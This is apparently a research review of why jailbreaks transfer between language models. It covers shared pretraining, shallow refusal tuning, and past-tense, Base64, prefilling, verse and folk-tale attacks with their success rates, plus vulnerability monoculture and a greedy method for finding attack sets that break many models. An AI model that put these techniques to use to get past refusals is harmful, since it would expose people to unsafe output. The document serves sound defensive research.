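The adjustment removes much of what the models agree on, so differences between runs make up a larger share of what is left. The percentages in the last column are shares of this smaller total, so a higher percentage doesn't mean that the runs have become more different. What the models agree on is mostly which templates and requests are strong in general. Whether a particular template works especially well with a particular request depends mainly on the run.

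The remainders still had a correlation of about 0.36 between models from different recipes, so these models share some weaknesses to particular combinations as well as a general weakness to strong attacks.

### Why two runs on the same text differ

The three runs of each recipe differed in starting point and in the order of the text. To find out which difference matters, Chang and colleagues pretrained four more models. Two repeated an original run on the researchers' own hardware, with the same starting point and order of text. The other two shared only the starting point or only the order with a given original run.

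Sharing only the starting point or only the order of the text made no measurable difference. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases and 0.823 for models that shared neither. Sharing both raised the correlation only slightly. The original and its exact repeats had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds (the numbers that fix the starting point and order) and 0.985 for two tunings of one run.

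Two runs with identical settings produce different models because graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes how the results are rounded. In a short test, the models' parameters differed after the first training step. By the end of a full run, a repeat with the same seed was 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed. Some of a model's weaknesses therefore depend on rounding differences that nobody could predict from the training text.

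The refusal mechanism seems much the same across training runs. The researchers took the refusal direction from one run, rotated it to fit a model from another run, and removed it there. On plain harmful requests, this produced, on average, 90% of the increase in compliance that came from removing the model's own direction. Removing the direction without rotating it first had almost no effect. This extends earlier results on refusal-direction transfer to models that share the same architecture, data and tuning, where we would most expect transfer to work.

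Models from different runs differ partly in how strongly each prompt triggers refusal. In another experiment, the researchers took two models from different runs and, while the first was answering, set its refusal signal for each prompt to match the second's. In the first three pairs they tried, the correlation between the two models' profiles rose from 0.80–0.84 to about 0.90. Across 12 such tests, the change closed 49% of the gap between the correlation for different runs and the correlation for two tunings of the same run. When the researchers assigned the second model's signals to the wrong prompts, the profiles became less alike. So a single number per prompt, measured at one late layer, accounts for about half of the difference between runs. The experiment used only one recipe, and the other half remains unexplained.

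### What this means for the prediction from image recognition

The theory of non-robust features predicts that two models trained on the same text will be vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, and they often are. But models trained with the same data, architecture and tuning still differ in which prompts break them, so these factors don't fully determine a model's vulnerabilities. The attacks that work on one such model but not another resemble Nakkiran's attacks on images, which rarely fooled any classifier except their target.

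The drop of 0.032 between recipes is in the direction the theory predicts but very small. Its small size is evidence against the idea that attacks depend on details of a particular dataset, such as chance associations that a different filter would remove. The result is still consistent with a broader version of the theory, in which models learn roughly the same things about stories, poems and dangerous requests from any large sample of the English web.

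We also can't conclude that the common 78% comes from the web. All 150 models also had the same architecture and safety tuning, and either could give them the same weaknesses. Some attacks may also be strong for reasons largely unrelated to any particular training set, such as making a request hard to recognise. The experiment measured how much the models have in common, but it held most of the possible causes fixed.

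A stronger test would compare models pretrained on text that differs much more, such as web pages for one group and books and scientific papers for the other, with the same safety tuning for both. Each group would need several runs to separate the effect of the text from variation between runs. If the correlation between the groups stayed near 0.78, shared web text would be a poor explanation for the common part. If it fell sharply, as it began to do for the most selective recipe, pretraining text would seem much more important.

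### Text affects how often models refuse

The recipe seems to affect how often a model complies more than which prompts it complies with. Chang and colleagues estimated that the recipe accounts for 49% of the variation in models' average compliance, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of tuning for 19%. These estimates are uncertain, with a 95% interval for the recipe of 12% to 70%. When a different classifier judged compliance, the recipe's share fell to 23%, while the pretraining run's rose to 49% and the tuning order's to 28%.

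Differences between runs can also mislead comparisons between datasets. When the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, the recipe that was less safe on average across its six models looked safer 23% of the time. Using three base models per recipe, each tuned once, cut the typical error in a recipe's average from 3.4 to 2.0 percentage points.

The text used late in pretraining can affect a model's refusals in a way that isn't visible at first. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six versions of a partly trained model, varying only the last 500 million tokens, about 1% of the text used up to then. For instance, one version finished on ordinary web pages and another on safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of them. After the same tuning on example answers, all six refused harmful requests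 about equally often.

The versions began to differ when the researchers trained them further to give answers that people prefer. This training wasn't meant to change refusals, but the refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points for the web version and 24 for the safety version. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach the models arithmetic, the rate fell by 17 and 6 points, respectively. A version trained on discussions of how AI models should behave was less consistently protected than the safety version, even though its training text contained more explicit refusals.

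The safety text also had to come last. Lu and colleagues trained two more versions on the same safety text and filtered web pages, in opposite orders. Averaged over three tests, refusal fell by about 21 points in the version trained on the safety text last and about 36 points in the version trained on it first. Smaller amounts of safety text helped less. When it made up 1% of earlier training, it prevented about 9 points of the drop in refusal, but at about 0.01% it prevented almost none.

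The refusals that survived were not well targeted, since the safety version also refused more harmless requests. The tests used plain harmful requests instead of jailbreaks, so they don't show whether the same attacks would work on each version. They do show that two models can look equally safe after tuning and still respond differently to the next stage of training because their pretraining data differed.

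### How far the results extend

The models in the 150-model study are much smaller than commercial models, and they are easy to attack. When Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison with models of 150 million and 300 million parameters, sharing a pretraining run raised the correlation by 0.204 and 0.211, respectively, compared with 0.171 for 1-billion-parameter models made from the same recipe. Sharing a run may therefore matter a little less in larger models, but three sizes, all small, are too few to predict what happens in a model hundreds of times bigger. Testing larger models would be expensive because it requires several complete pretraining runs on the same data.

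A comparison with OLMo 2 1B, a public model from Ai2, suggests that correlations are lower outside this set. Most of its pretraining text comes from DCLM-Baseline, and its tuning was nearly the same, but it was trained on about 4 trillion tokens, some 40 times as many as the models in this set. Its profile had an average correlation of 0.67 with those of the models pretrained on DCLM-Baseline, and 0.64 with those of all 150 models. The correlation was only 0.32 for the 150-million-parameter models pretrained on DCLM-Baseline, perhaps partly because they complied with most prompts and so had less varied profiles. Similar text therefore doesn't guarantee similar weaknesses when models differ in size or length of training.

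The most important limit is that all 150 models had identical safety tuning. To test its effect, the researchers retrained models from one recipe with safety examples from other public datasets. Sharing a run raised the correlation by about as much with the new examples (0.178) as with the old ones (0.175). But the correlations fell sharply between models with different safety examples.

| Pair of models | All prompts | WildJailbreak prompts | Human-written templates |
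|---|---|---|---|
| Different runs, same (original) safety examples | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Same run, different safety examples | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Different runs, different safety examples | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Across all prompts, changing the safety examples had more effect on which attacks worked than changing the pretraining run did. Chang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and they now limit their conclusion about pretraining runs to models with the same safety tuning.

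Nearly all of the shortfall comes from one source of test prompts. The original safety examples included almost 50,000 from WildJailbreak, a dataset that also supplied 2,000 of the test prompts, so only the models tuned on the original examples had been trained on prompts much like those in the test. The result was reversed on the templates written by people, where two models from the same pretraining run were more alike than two models tuned on the same safety examples. Whether pretraining or safety tuning matters more therefore depends on how closely an attack resembles the examples used to train the model to refuse.

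## Do attacks transfer because companies tune models for safety in similar ways?

If models mainly resist attacks that resemble the examples used in their safety tuning, companies that use similar examples should leave similar gaps. Their models could then share weaknesses even if they learned from different web pages and represent text differently. This explanation has good support for open-weight models, where researchers can inspect or repeat the tuning, but much of it is inferred for commercial models.

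### Two ways for safety tuning to fail

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt traced jailbreaks to two failures, which researchers still use to explain new attacks.

- Competing objectives: developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attack can set these aims against each other. If a user asks for a story in which a retired magician explains a coin trick, refusing means failing to write the story.
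- Mismatched generalization: pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety tuning does. A model may understand a question in Morse code without ever having learned to refuse one.

The first failure comes from aims that nearly all assistants share, and the second occurs because safety training covers fewer kinds of text than earlier training, so neither depends on how a model represents text. Two models with unrelated internals could both answer a harmful request written as a poem because neither company's safety examples included poems. An attack should fail to transfer to a model whose safety training has filled that gap, or to one that can't understand the attack.

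Wei and colleagues saw both limits when they tested 30 prompting methods, including controls, on three commercial models. They used 32 harmful requests and labelled the answers by hand.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| An encoding called Base64 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

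GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to decode the Base64 requests. Claude refused even a harmless request inside the role-play prompt, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play. That training seems to have blocked one kind of attack but not the others.

The two categories are broad enough to fit almost any jailbreak after the fact. Wei and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using the categories to design new attacks and controls. An attack that told GPT-4 to open its answer in an agreeable way worked on 22% of requests, but on only 6% when the required opening was a plain greeting. They acknowledge that they could only confirm their explanation indirectly, because the companies kept their training private.

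An open model offers more direct evidence of competing objectives. Chang and colleagues tested Ai2's OLMo 2 1B after each of three tuning stages. The model answered 25% of jailbreak prompts after the first stage, 39% after the second and 43% after the third, according to their automatic judge, which overcounts compliance. The share of harmless prompts it answered also rose, from 56% to 70%. The safety examples come in the first stage, so later training for other purposes seems to have made the model more willing to answer in general.

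### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Safety tuning can also give different models the same weakness by changing little beyond how their answers begin. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to two open-weight chat models. Llama 2 7B began 96% of its answers with one of two stock phrases, and Gemma 7B began 97% of its answers with a single phrase.

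The researchers then compared each chat model with its base model on the text of harmful answers. The two assigned very different probabilities to the first few tokens but similar ones to later tokens. A base model could seem safe if the researchers began its answer with the first words of a refusal. With the most effective phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2% for Llama's base model and from 85% to 1% for Gemma's. These models had already learned how to continue a refusal in pretraining, so tuning only had to teach them to start one.

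We can write the chance of a harmful answer as

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose tuning lowers the chance of a harmful opening to 1%, but the model still goes on to give a harmful answer after 90% of such openings. It then gives a harmful answer 0.9% of the time. If an attack raises the chance of a harmful opening to 80%, the model gives a harmful answer 72% of the time. If tuning had also lowered the 90% to 5%, the same attack would succeed only 4% of the time.

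Qi and colleagues explain why common tuning methods leave the second probability high. People who write example refusals refuse from the first word, so the examples never show an answer that starts badly and then recovers. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a bad start from which it could learn to recover. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) adds that these methods usually penalise large changes to a model's behaviour, which favours adjusting only a few tokens. Companies could therefore create the same weakness without sharing any examples.

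Qi and colleagues tested a remedy by tuning Llama 2 on 256 examples, many of which began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
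| Adversarial suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying the settings used to pick tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The remedy worked best against attacks that supply the opening and less well against suffixes, which suggests that suffixes also exploit something else. The tests didn't include stories or poems. A story could exploit the same weakness because it naturally opens with a scene instead of a refusal, but this is a guess.

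Researchers have since tried other remedies. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* argues that a common form of preference training is poorly suited to teaching refusal. Its method trains models to refuse even after they have started a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn can bring back a refusal mid-answer, so the model can still detect harm after it has begun to comply. With the method in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), supplying the start of a harmful answer still worked 44.5% of the time, compared with 69% to 73% for existing methods.

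Reasoning before answering doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in several reasoning models, the internal signal for refusal stayed strong through most of the reasoning but dropped sharply just before the answer. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the safety tuning of current models as shallow. Its method trains a model to assess the request and make an explicit decision before answering.

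### What different developers' tuning has in common

Most developers combine supervised tuning on example refusals with preference training. The overlap in their examples is easiest to document for open models. Tülu 3, the public tuning recipe behind OLMo 2 1B, takes its safety examples from the public datasets WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot. When Chang and colleagues needed a different set, they combined five other public sources, including data from Nvidia and Anthropic. Developers who rely on public data may well choose some of the same datasets.

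Shared tuning examples can also weaken refusals. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes filtering the Tülu data to remove examples that make models less safe. In Qwen 3 1.7B, filtering lowered the success rate of adversarial suffixes from 48% to 37%. It also lowered the success rate of ActorBreaker, an attack that uses ordinary conversation, from 43% to 36%. Removing random examples instead resulted in success rates of 52% and 42%. The base model was the same in each case, so the tuning data caused at least part of the tuned model's vulnerability.

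Developers may also train on text from another company's model, as Vicuna's did with ChatGPT's answers. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) tested whether a student model could learn safety from a teacher that was trained for safety during pretraining and came from a different model family. After further tuning that tends to weaken refusals, attacks on these students succeeded about 12% of the time, less often than on students with ordinary safety tuning but more often than on the teacher. Some of a model's safety can therefore pass between families, and gaps in its refusals might pass the same way.

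Companies have published some general methods for tuning commercial models for safety. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) names Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment. Both teach models to apply written principles. But companies rarely disclose their safety training examples, so outsiders can't tell how much these overlap or how many came from a competitor's model. Inferring similar tuning from similar weaknesses would be circular, because similar tuning is supposed to explain those weaknesses.

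### A change of tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) gives the clearest example of a gap in safety tuning. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past. For example, a question about how to make a coin vanish would become one about how magicians used to do it. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted a success if GPT-4 judged any of the answers to be a jailbreak. They then repeated the experiment with questions about the future.

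| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

A single past-tense rewording succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o, so repeated attempts explain only part of the effect. After 20 attempts, the success rate was 88% according to one judge, but 65% and 73% according to two others. OpenAI's o1 models often gave general information instead of detailed instructions, so their answers were less useful than their success rates suggest.

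The past-tense attack contains no persona, code or instruction that competes with safety, and every model tested could understand the past tense. The most natural explanation is therefore a gap in the safety training examples. But a question about history can have a different purpose from a request for instructions, so the rewording may also have made some requests seem more innocent.

Future-tense requests succeed less often than past-tense ones, which fits either explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety examples may include more requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat historical questions as more benign. They also found that the past tense worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Such requests may contain more telltale words that trigger a refusal in any tense.

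### What the repair shows

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix this weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo by tuning it on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, mixed with different amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the tuned models on 50 other requests and checked how often the models refused harmless requests on similar subjects.

| Share of past-tense refusals in the tuning data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
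|---|---|---|
| No extra tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

With the larger shares, the model may have resisted the attack partly by refusing more requests of every kind. The 2% mixture is better evidence because attack success fell by 50 percentage points while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 3.

After tuning on a few hundred examples, the model also refused past-tense requests that were not in the tuning data. It must therefore already have had most of what it needed to recognise such requests, and the examples taught it to refuse them. We would expect this if the original safety tuning had covered the past tense poorly.

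Still, the fact that further tuning fixed the weakness doesn't prove that earlier tuning caused it. The further tuning could have overridden a general tendency to treat historical questions as innocent. Researchers could also ask the tuned model harmless past-tense questions, such as how an explosive affected mining. If it refused many of them, it would have learned to refuse based on the wording instead of the harm in the request.

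There appear to be no published results for the past-tense attack on the flagship models of 2026. The closest evidence is *JailMeter* (2026), which tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer models. This makes it plausible that current models resist the past-tense attack better, but it isn't enough to suggest that every company has fixed the weakness.

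### Why verse and folk tales defeat refusals

Rewriting a request as a poem changes much more than the tense of a verb. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) examines why verse would stop a model from refusing, using one open-weight model, Qwen3-14B. The model gave unsafe answers to 10% of harmful requests in prose and 47% of the same requests in verse.

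They began by removing poetic devices, such as rhyme, metre, unusual word order and imagery, from poems that had worked. They also added the devices to prose requests that the model had refused. Each test used 30 pairs of poems and prose requests. Adding or removing a single device changed the outcome about 16% of the time. For example, removing rhyme restored refusals for 5 of the 30 poems, and adding rhyme to prose produced 7 unsafe answers.

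But rhyme itself didn't seem to cause those 7 failures. To make the lines rhyme, the researchers had replaced explicit harmful words with milder synonyms. So they tested the effect of vocabulary by putting the explicit words back into the poems and taking them out of the prose. This was the only vocabulary change that consistently affected whether the model refused. The result fits the past-tense study's suggestion that refusal depends partly on telltale words.

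Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that no single poetic device is necessary or sufficient, and that several unusual features work together with the changed vocabulary. In one example, the model kept giving harmful answers until the researchers removed nearly every device. The evidence that vocabulary matters is stronger than the evidence for this combined effect, because the tests were small and changing one device often changed the words as well. Making an equal number of neutral edits would show how often the outcome changes by chance.

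Next, for the first 50 tokens of each answer, they recorded the model's attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each earlier token. They averaged these weights by stage of the answer, group of layers and type of prompt token, such as punctuation, figurative language or harmful content. This reduced each prompt to 72 numbers.

A simple classifier could use these numbers to tell verse from prose 98.5% of the time. But within either format, similar classifiers correctly predicted whether the answer would be unsafe only about two-thirds of the time, where guessing would be right about half the time. Qwen therefore processes verse differently from prose, but that difference is of little use for predicting whether a particular poem will work.

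The near-perfect score for format may partly reflect length. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose requests, and longer text spreads the model's attention over more tokens. The researchers also didn't change the attention weights to see whether refusals returned, so their measurements don't show that attention causes the failure. They suggest that other parts of the model may matter more.

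*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) offers a related explanation but does not measure attention. The researchers wrote 40 science-fiction stories containing harmful material and asked 26 models to analyse them using a scholar's theory of folk tales. Of the answers, 71% were unsafe. The rate was 91% for models from Meta and Alibaba and 48% for Anthropic's. The paper is inconsistent about whether these figures cover all 40 stories or only the ten that worked best.

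Bisconti and colleagues think the tales combine both failures described in *Jailbroken*. The unusual form falls outside the safety examples, and the request for literary analysis gives the model a legitimate task that competes with refusing. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test the form and the request separately. The stories also supplied some of the harmful content, so a model could produce an unsafe answer partly by repeating material from the story. Repeating it is easier than supplying dangerous information from memory, so the tales are hard to compare with other attacks.

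### Did better tuning make newer models safer?

If gaps in tuning explain transfer, an attack should stop working once a company trains against it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that adversarial suffixes made for Vicuna worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but 1% to GPT-4o. In the September 2026 test of 23 models, one template always worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but never on three newer Claude models. The newer models presumably still learned from a lot of web text, so better tuning is a reasonable explanation.

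But newer products also have better filters. OpenAI's filters for the o1 models blocked 78% of direct harmful requests but only 27% of past-tense ones. The same change of wording therefore helped get past two separate safeguards. Filters can also fail on their own. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest known attack on the classifiers around Claude models evades them almost every time.

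A weakness that all models share equally does not easily explain differences between companies. In *Automating Deception* (2025), attacks spread over several messages almost never worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they succeeded on 33.5% of requests about illegal activities to GPT-4o mini. In a separate test of requests written as poems, Google's models were far more vulnerable than OpenAI's. The two tests covered different OpenAI models, and the products may have had different filters, but we would expect this reversal if each company had defended against some kinds of attack better than others.

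A newer release can be more vulnerable to a particular attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that persuasive rewordings succeeded on 0.4% of tries against Claude Fable 5 and 7.6% against Fable 5.1. The success rate of an attack that searches for better prompts rose much less in proportion, from 5.0% to 8.8%. A general loss of safety would not obviously produce such an uneven change. However, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic changed the model's tuning or something else.

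Some framings still work on models from more than one company. In *ADVERSA* (2026), presenting a request as graduate-level research succeeded at the first attempt on both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This could be a case of competing objectives, since companies want their models to help researchers. However, the study included only five conversations per model, too few for a reliable estimate of how often the framing works.

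### How to separate tuning from representations

Angell and colleagues attribute transfer mainly to representations, so they expect external filters to help more than further training. Extra tuning on a few hundred examples greatly reduced the past-tense weakness, even on new requests, which counts against this view. This evidence isn't decisive, since the tuning may also have changed the model's representations.

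A better test would give each of two base models two different kinds of safety tuning.

| | Safety tuning 1 | Safety tuning 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | A1 | A2 |
| Base model B | B1 | B2 |

If tuning matters more, attacks should transfer better between A1 and B1, which are tuned similarly, than between A1 and A2. If representations matter more, the opposite should hold, because A1 and A2 share a base model and so should represent harmless text in similar ways.

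Researchers have done parts of this experiment. Chang and colleagues changed the safety examples, but their result depended on which test prompts they used. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem changed the tuning method but compared only success rates, which don't show whether the same attacks worked on each version.

The full experiment would need base models from different companies, because models pretrained with the same recipe may be too similar. The tuned models should refuse about equally often overall, and the test attacks should be unlike either set of safety examples. Researchers should also repeat each kind of tuning several times and measure how similar the base models' representations are before tuning.

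Shared weaknesses may depend on both tuning and representations, with the same safety examples leaving the same gaps only in base models that group texts in similar ways. In that case, A1 and B1 would share far more weaknesses if their base models were alike than if they were not.

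## Could one attack compromise many deployed systems at once?

Shared weaknesses are most dangerous when many organisations depend on the models that have them. A jailbreak usually affects only the conversation in which someone types it, but a prompt injection on a web page can affect more systems because agents from several companies might read that page on the same day. The number of agents hijacked would depend on how similar their weaknesses are and what other safeguards they have.

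### Monoculture, from crops to algorithms

A region that grows a single variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. Security researchers apply the same idea to software, since one exploit can spread through a network of computers that all run the same program. Geer and colleagues argued in a 2003 report that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk. The equivalent for AI is a vulnerability monoculture, a group of models with such similar weaknesses that a few attacks break most of them.

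Monoculture can do harm even without an attacker, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate algorithmic ranking available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

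Suppose three applicants are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm's does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire under the Mallows model, a standard way to describe noisy rankings, is as follows.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
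| The algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets a hire worth 1.236 on average, slightly less than the 1.241 it would get if neither did. The firm that hires second has to take the second choice from the same list, whereas an independent ranking would give it a new assessment of the candidates.

The loss in this example is tiny, and a much better algorithm would leave both firms better off. The theorem establishes only that, under two conditions on the rankings, some improvement in accuracy produces this outcome. It applies to firms competing for the same people, so it doesn't carry over directly to chatbots. But it shows how a monoculture can arise from sensible choices by each firm, such as buying the best model on the market.

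### Do shared data and shared models cause shared failures?

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems that share components tend to fail the same people. They compared how often every system fails a person with how often this would happen by chance:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

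If two systems each fail 10% of people, chance predicts that both will fail 1%. If both actually fail 3%, homogenization is 3.

The researchers first trained simple classifiers on German credit records and US census data, for tasks such as predicting whether someone has a job or health insurance. The classifiers for different tasks learned either from the same people's records or from separate sets of records from the same source. Sharing records generally increased homogenization, with some exceptions. It hardly changed the classifiers' error rates, so a company that checked only each system's accuracy would have missed the difference.

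Sharing a model had less consistent effects. For predictions about photographs of celebrities, classifiers built on a shared image model had less homogeneous failures than ones trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. For text, the result depended on how they adapted the shared language model to each task. Leaving the model unchanged and training a simple classifier on top produced the most homogeneous failures. Adjusting 0.08% of the model's parameters homogenized failures about as much as adjusting all of them. Two products built on the same model may therefore share more or fewer failures, depending on how each company adapts it.

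In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) explain when companies can avoid joint failures without collecting new data. If a model makes a mistake because of chance events in training, another training run on the same data may avoid it. But if the data contain nothing relevant, every run is likely to fail. For example, if one person in 1,000 belongs to a rare group, a random set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including no members of that group. Every model trained on a set without them would have the same blind spot. With 3,000 records, the chance of missing the group drops to 5%.

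The proofs concern simple yes-or-no classifiers, but the same reasoning could apply to safety tuning when a shared set of refusal examples leaves out a whole kind of text, such as poems.

### When models give the same wrong answer

Language models also make many of the same ordinary mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong on a multiple-choice question.

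| Set of results | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more with each other, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face after allowing for other factors such as accuracy. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. Buying the best model from each of several vendors may therefore provide less variety than it seems.

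Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés, about 20% of applicants got none. But all the firms had the same job description, so some of the models' agreement on whom to reject could reflect applicants who were a poor fit.

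Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and some questions are hard for all models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the same two sets of results, allowing for the difficulty of each question and answer choice. The excess agreement shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

But correcting for difficulty can hide a real monoculture, because researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in a study has the same weakness, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost unrelated. When the researchers added models from other companies, the similarity among OpenAI's models became visible. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of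 agreement.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, because they face the same outcomes. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that the three models reason alike.

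Researchers studying why attacks transfer need to correct for difficulty, so that they can separate attacks that are strong on every model from weaknesses that a particular pair of models shares. An organisation worried about mass compromise should count both, because an attack that works across systems is dangerous whatever the reason.

Correlated mistakes are also different from successful attacks. Benchmark questions are a fixed set that nobody chose to make a particular model fail, whereas an attacker searches for the rare inputs that work. If two models each break on 1% of prompts, independently of each other, only one prompt in 10,000 breaks both, but an attacker who can try 100,000 prompts should find about ten that do. Low correlation therefore lengthens the search but doesn't rule out success. High correlation on exam questions, in turn, doesn't show that two models fail to refuse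 the same requests.

### How many attacks would break most of the models?

A transfer rate describes what one attack does, but an attacker could use several. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced Systemic Adversarial Robustness (SAR) in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, published in October. For a given harmful request and pool of models,

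SAR = fewest attacks that together break the chosen share of models / number of models in the pool

Suppose there are five models and three possible attacks. Attack a breaks models 1, 2 and 3, attack b breaks 3 and 4, and attack c breaks only 5. An attacker needs two attacks, such as a and b, to break four of the five models (80%), so SAR is 2/5, or 0.4. Breaking all five takes all three attacks, so SAR is 0.6. If no set of attacks breaks the chosen share of models, SAR is 1 by definition. A low value means the models share many weaknesses.

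Individual success rates can't show whether one attack would compromise many models. If five models are tested with the same five attacks and each model breaks on exactly one, every model has an attack success rate of 20%. If they all break on the same attack, that attack alone compromises the whole pool, so the SAR for full coverage is 0.2. If each breaks on a different attack, full coverage takes all five attacks, and the SAR is 1.

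Finding the true minimum would mean checking every combination of possible attacks, which is impractical. The researchers instead estimate it greedily:

1. Search for an attack that breaks as many models in the pool as possible.
2. Record the attack and set aside the models it broke.
3. Search again, aiming only at the remaining models.
4. If the joint search breaks none of them, try to break a single one, and drop it from the search if that fails too.
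5. Stop after breaking the chosen share of models, or when no models remain.

Choosing the best attack at each step can produce a larger set than necessary. Suppose one attack breaks models 1 to 4 of a pool of six, a second breaks 1, 2 and 5, and a third breaks 3, 4 and 6. The greedy method starts with the first attack and then needs both of the others, though the second and third alone would have broken all six models.

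Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of error. If every search found the best available attack, the estimate for full coverage of a pool of eight would be at most about 3.1 times the true minimum. Real searches can miss strong attacks, however, and the proof doesn't limit the error this adds. The estimate is therefore an upper bound, and the pool may be easier to break than estimated.

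The AI Security Leaderboard's results from July 2026 give a rough idea of SAR for commercial products. Some of the attacks were universal jailbreaks on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If we count a universal jailbreak as a break, a single attack covers half of these four models, for a SAR of 0.25. Even all of the attacks together would not cover three-quarters of them.

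SAR also gives every model equal weight, however many people use it. An attack that breaks one of five models covers only 20% of the pool, but most users could be exposed if that model handles 70% of the traffic. Estimating how much harm an attack could do in practice would require data on each model's usage.

### Does distillation make a group easier to break?

The same study tested whether models become easier to break as a group when they learn from the same teacher model. The researchers trained two pools of open-weight models on answers from DeepSeek-R1, then on answers from a Claude model. Before training and after each stage, they estimated the number of attacks needed, averaged over 100 harmful requests.

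| Pool | Models to break | Attacks needed at first | After DeepSeek-R1's answers | After Claude's answers as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | All | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models | Half | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Eight models | All | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models | Half | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

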